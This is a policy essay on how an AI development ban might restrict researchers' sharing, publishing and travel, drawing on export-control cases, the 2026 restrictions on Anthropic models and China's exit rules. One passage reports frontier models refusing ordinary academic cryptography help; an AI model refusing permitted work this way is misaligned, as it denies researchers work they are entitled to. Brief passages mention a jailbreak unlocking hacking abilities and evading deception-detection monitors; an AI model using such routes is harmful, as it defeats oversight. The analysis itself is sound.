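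When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth proposed replacing him with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar. The university's export control officer reviewed the project, concluded that the data was restricted, and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. Roth took a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop with restricted files. Nobody opened the files, but in China Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

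A jury convicted Roth on 17 counts in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Prosecutors never charged either student. The Iran Times describes the case as the first use of the act against sharing technical data, rather than hardware, with foreigners at a college.

Roth argued on appeal that the work was not yet military, because the company planned to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first. The court disagreed and held that the law covers every stage of a project whose final goal is a weapon. That test was easy to apply because the Air Force had stated the goal in the contract, but a new method for training neural networks rarely has such a clear purpose.

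The court also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data was on the official list of restricted items. The officer's warning made his knowledge much easier to prove. Under a development ban, researchers would need similarly clear notice of which methods they may not share. Without it, careless people could go to prison, and deliberate violators could plausibly claim ignorance.

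### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had released it only to selected users.

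The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relays reports that another American company had told officials about a technique that could unlock the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

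An American could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, but the Commerce Department's order applied to foreigners because export law gives the department power over what reaches foreign persons. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

On June 26 the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which exempted a group of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic agreed to add filters to Fable 5 that would block more hacking-related requests, even though some ordinary programming tasks would temporarily go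 to an older model. Anthropic also planned to give the government access to future models before release.

Public accounts give only an outline of what Anthropic's foreign staff could do during those 18 days. They could still use the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but could not lawfully use either restricted model for the first two weeks. From June 26 they could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement does not make clear whether its American employees kept internal access in the meantime. It is also not public how many foreign employees had to change projects, or whether any resigned. Eighteen days would be too short to show much effect on recruitment.

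The episode still shows why it is difficult to restrict a research workforce's access by nationality. American employers must check that new hires may legally work, so Anthropic should have been able to list its foreign employees fairly quickly. Cutting off their access to a model is harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies would also have to find every internal tool and automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model. A foreign engineer might use the model without knowing it, for example by requesting a code review from software that relies on it.

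Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can sometimes themselves be controlled technology. An American engineer who pasted such an answer into a team chat could therefore make a deemed export to every foreign person in the chat. They recommend logging employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers, since a record of who opened which files would not include information that a model produces on demand.

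### A private letter with the force of law

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department informs a particular company that it needs a license for something the general rules may allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The government keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule.

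According to Mayer Brown, the Anthropic letter cited the power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security and the power to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither power had previously supported a license requirement for every foreign person in the world. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

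The tool's best feature is its speed. If a government discovered that a company was about to share a dangerous training method abroad, it could act the same day instead of waiting months for a new law. BIS also has investigators and a record of prosecutions. Its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* records 65 convictions of people and companies and 455 warning letters, though many of the criminal cases involved physical goods, such as firearms and aircraft parts.

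Secrecy lets the government issue the letters quickly, but it also makes them hard to check. Anthropic said its letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and other AI companies could not tell whether their own models would meet the same standard. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply chain risk in February. A published order might have settled that suspicion or given a court better grounds to examine it. If a ban relied on private letters, researchers would likewise have to guess which conversations were illegal.

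Existing staff may not be able to handle a larger system. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff, and the average export license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS says in its annual report that 62 days is well within the legal benchmark of 90. It also reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown happened before the recent staff losses. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 30% of respondents believed that BIS follows its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. Companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

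If 8,000 of 20,000 covered researchers were foreign persons and each needed a license, their employers would file more than ten times as many applications as the number of deemed-export licenses BIS approved in 2021. The new applications would equal about a quarter of all those BIS processed in 2025. If each researcher had to stay off controlled work for 62 days, the field would lose about 1,360 person-years of that work. Some of the lost work would be research that a ban is meant to slow, but some would be safety research.

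### Nationality as a measure of risk

Citizenship is some evidence of risk. People may be more likely to move to a country where they already have family and can work without a visa, and a government can put pressure on relatives who live under its control. But most foreign researchers will never pass on a secret, and Americans can sell secrets too. The deemed-export rule also treats people differently when their risk may be the same. It stops applying to a Chinese engineer who gets a green card, even though the card does not make the engineer more trustworthy.

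The United States would also have trouble replacing the people it excluded. Khawam and Schnabel cite figures showing that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. They also relay a report by The Information that the White House considered going further and barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected. Such a rule could push researchers toward states outside the ban, as prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists may already have done.

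American officials made a similar choice about advanced chips. In October 2022 they tightened controls on exports of chip technology to China to hold back its chip industry, but let companies share much of the same technology with Chinese citizens in the United States without a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* describes this exclusion, which officials adopted because they feared that licensing would harm American innovation. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the OIG, warned in 2023 that the exclusion could let controlled technology reach China. The watchdog was probably right about the risk, but officials had judged that the American chip industry could not easily do without its Chinese engineers.

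### Binding citizens as well as foreigners

Even a perfectly enforced deemed-export rule would not solve the main problem of a development ban. It would stop an American engineer from teaching a banned method to a Chinese colleague, but not from using the method or teaching it to other Americans. In the Roth case, Bonds could lawfully work with the data that Dai was not supposed to see, but a development ban would require both students to stop.

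Suppose an American engineer on a controlled AI project wants to explain an unpublished training method, and BIS requires a license to release it to China. The table compares the existing rule with one a ban might use.

| Listener | Deemed-export rule | Sharing rule under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| American who does not work on the project | Free to hear it | Needs permission |
| Chinese citizen with a green card who does not work on the project | Free to hear it | Needs permission |
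| Chinese citizen on a work visa who does not work on the project | Needs a license | Needs permission |
| Chinese inspector checking the project under a treaty | Needs a license | Free to hear what the inspection requires |

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put Chinese auditors inside former American AI laboratories. Showing them controlled code there would be a deemed export, so without an exemption, the United States could block an inspection by leaving a license application unanswered. Lawmakers could copy the exception that American export rules already make for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

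Lawmakers would also have to extend the controls to citizens. Export law offers a partial model, since the October 2022 chip rules restrict how Americans, wherever they work, may help China make advanced chips. BIS reports that China's main chipmakers then scaled back their plans. But the same rules cut off equipment and components, so the restriction on people may have contributed little. That restriction covers only help to a foreign industry, and a ban would need to cover the same work at home.

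The fundamental research exemption would need the largest change. It protects open research, which produced most of the published advances behind DeepSeek-V3. It also gives companies a reason to publish, because publishing a method can free it from export controls. Under a ban, publishing a dangerous method would be one of the most damaging things a company could do with it. Lawmakers could remove banned research from the exemption and leave the rest of university science alone, but American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech.

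### What a shared rule could use instead

If the United States, China and other countries joined the same ban, a rule against sharing restricted research with foreigners would make little sense. It would obstruct joint safety research and inspections while leaving each country's own experts free to talk among themselves. Members could instead allow sharing only with people who have permission to work on the particular project, whatever their nationality. Governments already protect nuclear secrets similarly, by requiring both a clearance and a need to know.

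Permission alone would not show where the information might go next, so the members could also consider where the recipient works and require a stricter review if the employer is in a state outside the ban. This would cover an American who takes a job in such a state, whom a citizenship test would miss. It would also let an Iranian citizen who has settled in Britain join a controlled project there on the same terms as a British colleague.

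People who live in a member state but have close ties to a state outside the ban could be vetted on their contacts and conduct. Similarly, a provision of the American arms rules already lets a foreign company share American military data with some employees of other nationalities if it screens them for close contacts with certain countries. Nationality alone does not exclude these employees, but the screening still weighs more heavily on immigrants with family abroad.

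A shared rule would also require each member to accept the others' decisions about who has permission. If China approved 5,000 people for controlled research, American officials would want to know who they were and what they were working on, and China would want the same information about American researchers. The treaty body could keep a common list, but each government would then have to give its rivals the names of its best AI experts. A government running a secret project would leave its own researchers off the list and let them share whatever they liked.

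## Restricting what researchers teach and publish

A rule that limits sharing to people with permission can work for conversations, because the speaker knows who is listening. But anyone can read a published paper, including researchers in states outside the ban, and its author cannot take it back. A development ban would therefore have to limit publishing and teaching as well, which would limit academic freedom.

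The professor of optimization in the earlier example exercises that freedom in fairly ordinary ways, by choosing questions, publishing the answers, lecturing on them, supervising doctoral students and writing papers with colleagues abroad. If officials classified this work as banned research, all five activities would have to stop, since the draft treaty's clause on teaching would also apply. If they classified it as controlled, the professor could continue but might need approval for each paper, student and coauthor.

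### The right to do research

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2020 that researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods and to cooperate with others, including colleagues abroad. The committee's earlier comment on the right to education covers teaching and discussion.

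Under Article 4, a government may restrict these rights only by law, only in ways compatible with their nature, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as promoting the general welfare. The requirement to act by law is harder to meet if officials can redefine banned research whenever methods change, because researchers could not look up in advance what the law forbids. China ratified the covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so American researchers must rely on the Constitution.

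The First Amendment protects publishing more strongly than teaching or experiments. Courts presume that an order against publication (a prior restraint) is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Protection for teaching depends partly on the audience. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a law against training foreign terrorist organizations, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish group peaceful ways of settling disputes. Protection for experiments is the least certain, because the Court has never decided whether the First Amendment covers them.

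Researchers can also sign away some of this protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review, and it made him give up his earnings from a book he had published without review. But in 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that required Stanford University to get official approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. An AI authority could make review a condition of a license. That condition would be more like Stanford's clause than Snepp's agreement, unless the government had given the researchers its own secrets.

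### Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

The US Atomic Energy Act treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" until officials release it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because, unlike other government secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it. Scher cites the doctrine as a precedent for restricting the spread of AI research ideas.

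The doctrine's main test in court came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let an amateur build one. He also thought that nobody could undo the harm if he wrongly allowed publication.

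While the case was on appeal, a researcher found a weapons report with information similar to that in Morland's article on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that described much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November.

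No appeals court ever ruled, so it remains unsettled whether born secrecy can constitutionally apply to a private citizen's own work. Warren's order was only preliminary, and it covered a subject with almost no civilian use. A government that declared AI training methods secret by default would have a harder case to make, because those methods have many civilian uses. It would also have to deal with many more people who, like Morland, could work out the restricted information on their own.

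### Cryptographers and voluntary review

Cryptography is the closest parallel in computer science. It consists largely of mathematics and code, a talented outsider can advance it, and governments consider it vital to national security. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had faced little serious competition from universities.

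In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private individual, wrote to an engineering society, warning that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could violate arms export law. Although the letter had no legal force, Stanford's lawyer advised two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, not to present their work at a conference that October. Hellman, who had more job security, presented it for them. The following year, the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after an outcry.

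The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. Authors could refuse any changes the agency requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, but many never did, and open research on cryptography grew rapidly during the 1980s.

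Merkle's later work shows how the arrangement could fail. In 1989 his employer, Xerox, sent the NSA his paper describing two fast new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it. The agency had leverage over Xerox, a government contractor, and the company agreed. But it had no leverage over the paper's other readers, and one of them, an outside reviewer, gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

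Full secrecy lasted longer, but not indefinitely. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rediscovered and published in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ kept his work secret, but gained only about four years by doing so, in a field with few researchers. Such a delay might be worthwhile for a ban intended to delay development by a few years, but it would do little for one meant to last decades.

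### Source code as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued, and a trial judge ruled the licensing rules unconstitutional in December 1996. By then Bernstein was about to teach a cryptography course and wanted to share code with his students.

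A federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999, by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no review by a judge. The dissenting judge thought code was mainly a means of making a machine work. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the panel never ruled. Also in 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

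A ban could restrict some publication of training code, but its rules would need clear standards, deadlines and access to a court. Model weights may have less protection than code, because no person can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers.

### The code-breaking pause of 2026

The dispute over cryptography returned when AI systems became good at it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details.

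The government treated later discoveries differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

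The New York Times reported on December 3 that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, added that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. It also reported that the NSA was considering three further measures:

- people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
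- the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first
- companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for contractors on secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

The extent of the pause is disputed. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied, and Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency has challenged accounts that it asked for a pause. Anthropic (2026) did not announce a pause in its joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. The companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had reported them to the government and were withholding their methods. They were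 also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports delaying disclosure of a flaw while people assess and repair it, but opposes slowing the research that finds flaws (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Slowing honest researchers would leave adversaries free to find the same flaws, and no one can count on keeping mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but the companies make much the same case in their statement. The companies also made their discoveries separately, which is good evidence that rivals can find the same thing.

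One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problems, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of that lead. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

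University researchers may also lose the tools they need to study certain questions. In the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, University of Michigan cryptographer Grubbs (2026) relays reports from colleagues that frontier models now refuse to help with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. No official has forbidden the research. A professor could challenge a government order under the First Amendment, but the amendment does not require a private company to help.

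In a podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling encryption a special case because the state has a strong interest in it. Goldwasser's argument applies only partly to a development ban. Engineers can replace an encryption system after researchers publish a flaw in it, but there would be no similar fix after a paper gave every reader a much better training method. Goldwasser's warning about adversaries also assumes that they keep working, which a widely enforced ban would try to prevent.

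### Refusing to teach particular nationals

Some governments have restricted teaching by excluding certain students. In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which called on all states to prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of missiles to carry nuclear weapons. The Council left each state to decide which subjects and students this covered.

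The Netherlands excluded Iranian nationals, including those who were also Dutch citizens, from certain nuclear sites and from a list of master's courses unless a minister granted an exemption. A group of Iranian-born residents sued, and in February 2010 a court in The Hague held that the rule discriminated by nationality without adequate justification. An appeals court agreed, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2012. The state had a legitimate aim, but it had not shown why it needed to exclude a whole nationality when it could have assessed individuals.

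The University of Massachusetts Amherst made a similar mistake without being ordered to. In February 2015 it announced that it would no longer admit Iranian students to some science and engineering programs, citing American sanctions law. It reversed the policy within days, after the State Department explained that the law did not require it. Universities have little to gain from testing the limits of a vague security law, so an AI ban that prohibited teaching "dangerous" methods would probably lead some to drop lawful courses or reject students they could lawfully admit.

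A teaching restriction under a ban would make more sense if it applied to specific content, regardless of who the student is. Even then, restricting introductory courses on neural networks would achieve little, because textbooks cover most of the same material. Supervision is the greater risk, because an experienced researcher spends years teaching one student which experiments to trust. Officials could restrict supervision on banned projects without regulating lecture courses.

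### A possible procedure for reviewing papers

Under Scher's proposal to review controlled research before publication, computer scientists, who often develop code in public, would have to keep controlled code private until it was approved. Scher does not specify a review procedure, but American law suggests what it would need. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, to block a film, must go to court and prove its case. The Bernstein majority applied similar requirements to encryption licenses.

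A review that followed them could run like this:

1. The author sends the authority the paper, any code and a summary of what is already public. Research outside the controlled category needs no review.
2. Software checks the submission within three days. It clears papers that clearly contain no new training method and sends the rest to a panel.
3. The panel consists of two researchers from outside the authority and one security official. It has 30 days to decide.
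4. The panel asks whether the paper would substantially help someone build a banned system, compared with what is already public, and whether that harm outweighs the paper's value for safety. It must identify the passages that cause concern.
5. The panel clears the paper, asks for cuts or limits the full version to approved readers. If the author objects, the authority has ten days to seek a court order. Otherwise the author may publish.
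6. A judge with an independent technical adviser decides within 60 days. The author sees the reasons, and the authority has to prove its case.
7. Any order expires after two years unless the authority proves its case again.

A ruling on a contested paper could take 103 days. This is longer than the 93-day lag Raschka measured for the best open-weight model, so under today's conditions competitors might catch up before the judge ruled.

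Reviewing results should be easier than reviewing plans, since a finished paper includes the findings. A panel would have recognized the importance of the Chinchilla rule at once, because the paper showed how to train better models with the same computation. The transformer paper would have been harder to judge, because even its results mainly showed better translation with less computation.

Expert panels can also change their minds. In December 2011 the biosecurity board NSABB recommended that two journals leave out the methods from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board supported publishing both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. One of the lead scientists had described his results at a conference before the board gave its advice. By the end of a project, students, colleagues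 and journal referees have learned the result, so review at that stage works best if they have also agreed to keep drafts private.

### Asilomar and the case for narrow limits

Defenders of research restrictions can point to biologists who restricted their own work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The rules barred only a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and later relaxed them as the risks turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and genetic engineering flourished.

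The best argument for restricting AI research is that the restrictions could be similarly narrow. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions they propose as narrowly targeted. If that is right, most AI researchers could keep publishing and teaching, and the few who could not would lose some freedom for everyone's safety.

The comparison with Asilomar is weaker than it looks. The biologists agreed on their own limits, and their pause lasted about seven months, whereas Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades. More importantly, Asilomar restricted experiments but not papers. A biologist could tell that an experiment used genes from a dangerous pathogen, but a reviewer of AI research often can't predict what an idea will lead to.

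Safety researchers also object that they need openness for the same reason cryptographers do. If a company says it can detect when a model is deceiving its users, outsiders need enough detail to try to defeat the method. Publishing that detail may also help people who want to avoid detection. Scher acknowledges that research on enforcing a ban could similarly guide evaders, but judges that the benefits of publishing it outweigh the risk. Under compulsory review, a panel would make that judgment instead, and officials might be tempted to suppress a paper that exposed weaknesses in their own monitoring.

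These objections rule out reviewing everything that might someday advance AI. They are much weaker against reviewing papers that report a large, measured reduction in training computation, because a panel would have a result to assess. For most other work, a government could follow the example of Asilomar and restrict experiments instead of papers, by requiring permission for large training runs.

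Safety papers could follow the rule that Goldwasser recommends for cryptography. A team that found a way around a common monitoring system would tell the system's operators first, give them a fixed period to repair it, and then publish.

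## Restricting travel and emigration

A researcher barred from publishing a method could still move abroad and use it there. Governments can prevent this in several ways, and China has reportedly used most of them on its AI experts since early 2025. China does this to keep valuable skills away from the United States, not to enforce a development ban, and the experts it keeps at home still build advanced AI. Its example is therefore more useful for understanding how travel controls work than for judging whether they would help a ban.

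### From reporting a trip to an exit ban

The mildest control is a duty to report trips. Employees of American defense contractors who hold security clearances, for example, must report personal travel abroad before they go. Officials can then warn them about foreign recruiters and question them when they return. But reporting doesn't stop anyone from leaving, and someone planning to emigrate could report the trip as a two-week vacation.

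Officials who issue exit permits can allow some trips and block others, for example by letting an engineer attend a conference in Singapore but not visit a competitor in California. They can also block a trip without openly refusing it, by leaving the application unanswered.

Some employers keep their employees' passports and return them only for approved trips, which makes it hard to leave quickly, even in a family emergency. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that an employer holding a passport is legally different from a formal exit restriction. The restriction exists only once a competent authority has imposed it and told the immigration service. An employee without a passport is equally unable to leave the country, but may have no official decision to appeal.

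An exit ban, unlike a refused permit, covers every destination and purpose until it expires or the authority lifts it. It works better for a few suspects than for a whole profession, because each case requires a separate decision.

### Iranian scientists on the UN list

The UN Security Council can also restrict travel by telling countries whom to keep out. Resolution 1737, which led the Netherlands to exclude Iranian students, also named several people in Iran's nuclear program and asked states to watch for them at their borders. Resolution 1747 added more names in March 2007, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, both senior defense ministry scientists. From 2008 the Council required states to refuse entry to some of the listed people, and in June 2010 it extended the requirement to the rest. States did not have to turn away their own citizens, and a committee could grant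 exceptions.

These bans do not need the cooperation of the scientists' own government, which is useful when that government is breaking the rules, but they do not stop scientists from working in their own country. Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's atomic energy organization in 2011, and that September he addressed the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual conference in Vienna. Iran installed thousands more centrifuges while the bans were in force. This is weak evidence against travel bans in general, since the listed scientists already had much of the knowledge they needed and the Council was mainly trying to pressure their government.

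A public list can also endanger the people on it. An attack near Tehran killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israeli strikes killed Abbasi-Davani in June 2025. Foreign intelligence services had little need of the UN list to identify these men, but a list of lesser-known AI researchers might reveal more.

A UN list could help against a secret AI project in a small state outside the ban, but much less against one in the United States or China, because both can veto Security Council resolutions.

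### China's informal controls, 2025 to May 2026

Most of what is known about China's early controls comes from anonymous sources. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* relays a Wall Street Journal report from early 2025 that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, though there was no official ban. The officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal China's technical progress, or that American authorities might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

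In March 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention, reports emerged that the company's staff were handing over their passports. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the reason given for such requests is that the work could expose researchers to state or commercial secrets. Some people are told that the requests are company policy, and others that they are government guidance.

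A year later, China used an exit ban in a dispute over a company sale. Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred Manus's co-founders from leaving while it reviewed the deal. In April the government ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. China could stop the founders from leaving despite the company's move because they were in the country when officials acted.

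On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel approval requirement to some AI staff at private companies. According to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad if they did advanced AI work that officials consider strategically important. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that China had already held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies for years.

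The Next Web adds that researchers at other private companies were surrendering their passports. Nusca's summary of the same Bloomberg report mentions only approval for travel, so the claim about passports is less certain. The Next Web also suggests that the controls could eventually affect several thousand researchers, but does not explain the figure.

### The published rules of July and September 2026

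China's new regulations on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed them on May 5, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). Article 13 forbids investors to transfer export-prohibited technology by sending technical staff across borders or organizing people to work abroad, according to an unofficial translation, *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*. The law firm CMS explains in *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* that cross-border technical guidance and training also count as transfers.

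This rule covers much of what a departing team would do for a foreign company. But it applies to investors and to technology that China already controls, so it is not a general ban on engineers taking jobs abroad. *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, is more critical and argues that the regulations give the state tremendous power over all outbound investment.

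A second set of rules, the State Council's provisions on leaving and entering China, took effect on September 15. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table summarizes them from the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
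| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's provincial government once diplomats or other bodies have verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
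| Breaking rules such as those on export control or technology trade, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | No fixed limit |

The third ground matters most for AI researchers. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that this ground, unlike the other two, has no fixed time limit. The deciding department must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 allows it to withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Someone could therefore learn of a ban only at the airport and not be told why.

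Lawyers disagree about how far the new power goes. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, concludes that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, even where nobody has broken a particular export rule. Song and Guan read Article 4 more narrowly, arguing that a person must have committed a relevant violation and that officials may not ban someone merely because of a job or employer. The article's wording supports them, since it requires both a violation and a possible danger. But an older law already let central departments stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security, so the narrower reading may not protect researchers much.

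Song and Guan also find that the September provisions do not create a new system of general exit approval. The approvals that Bloomberg described in May must therefore have another basis, possibly China's secrecy law, which requires people in classified posts to get permission before going abroad. That would fit the justification reported by The Next Web, but the government has not published a rule placing private AI researchers in that category.

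### Spouses and children

In late September 2026, news outlets in several languages reported that China had extended its travel controls to experts' families. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) and *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) both attribute the news to a Bloomberg report of September 28, which relied on anonymous sources, so the wide coverage does not independently confirm it.

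Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now need approval to go abroad, even for a short trip. Two sources said agencies had told several experts to get clearance for their relatives' travel. As 黃 notes, the measures are not a complete ban on leaving, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of all restricted experts. The government reportedly plans to extend them to more people over time.

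Restricting relatives' travel can make a travel permit less risky for the state. An engineer is more likely to return from a conference if a spouse and child have to stay at home. But the relatives may know nothing about AI, and the secrecy law would not obviously apply to them. Article 4 would not cover them either unless they had broken a rule themselves.

### Beijing's reasons and its critics

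The government has published reasons for the September provisions, but not for the reported controls on AI experts. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives the official aims as standardizing border management, protecting travelers' rights, and safeguarding sovereignty, security and development interests. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) adds that new challenges have emerged as the country opens up. Some of these challenges are unrelated to technology, such as criminals tricking Chinese citizens into going abroad and forcing them to work in online scams, which the provisions are partly meant to prevent.

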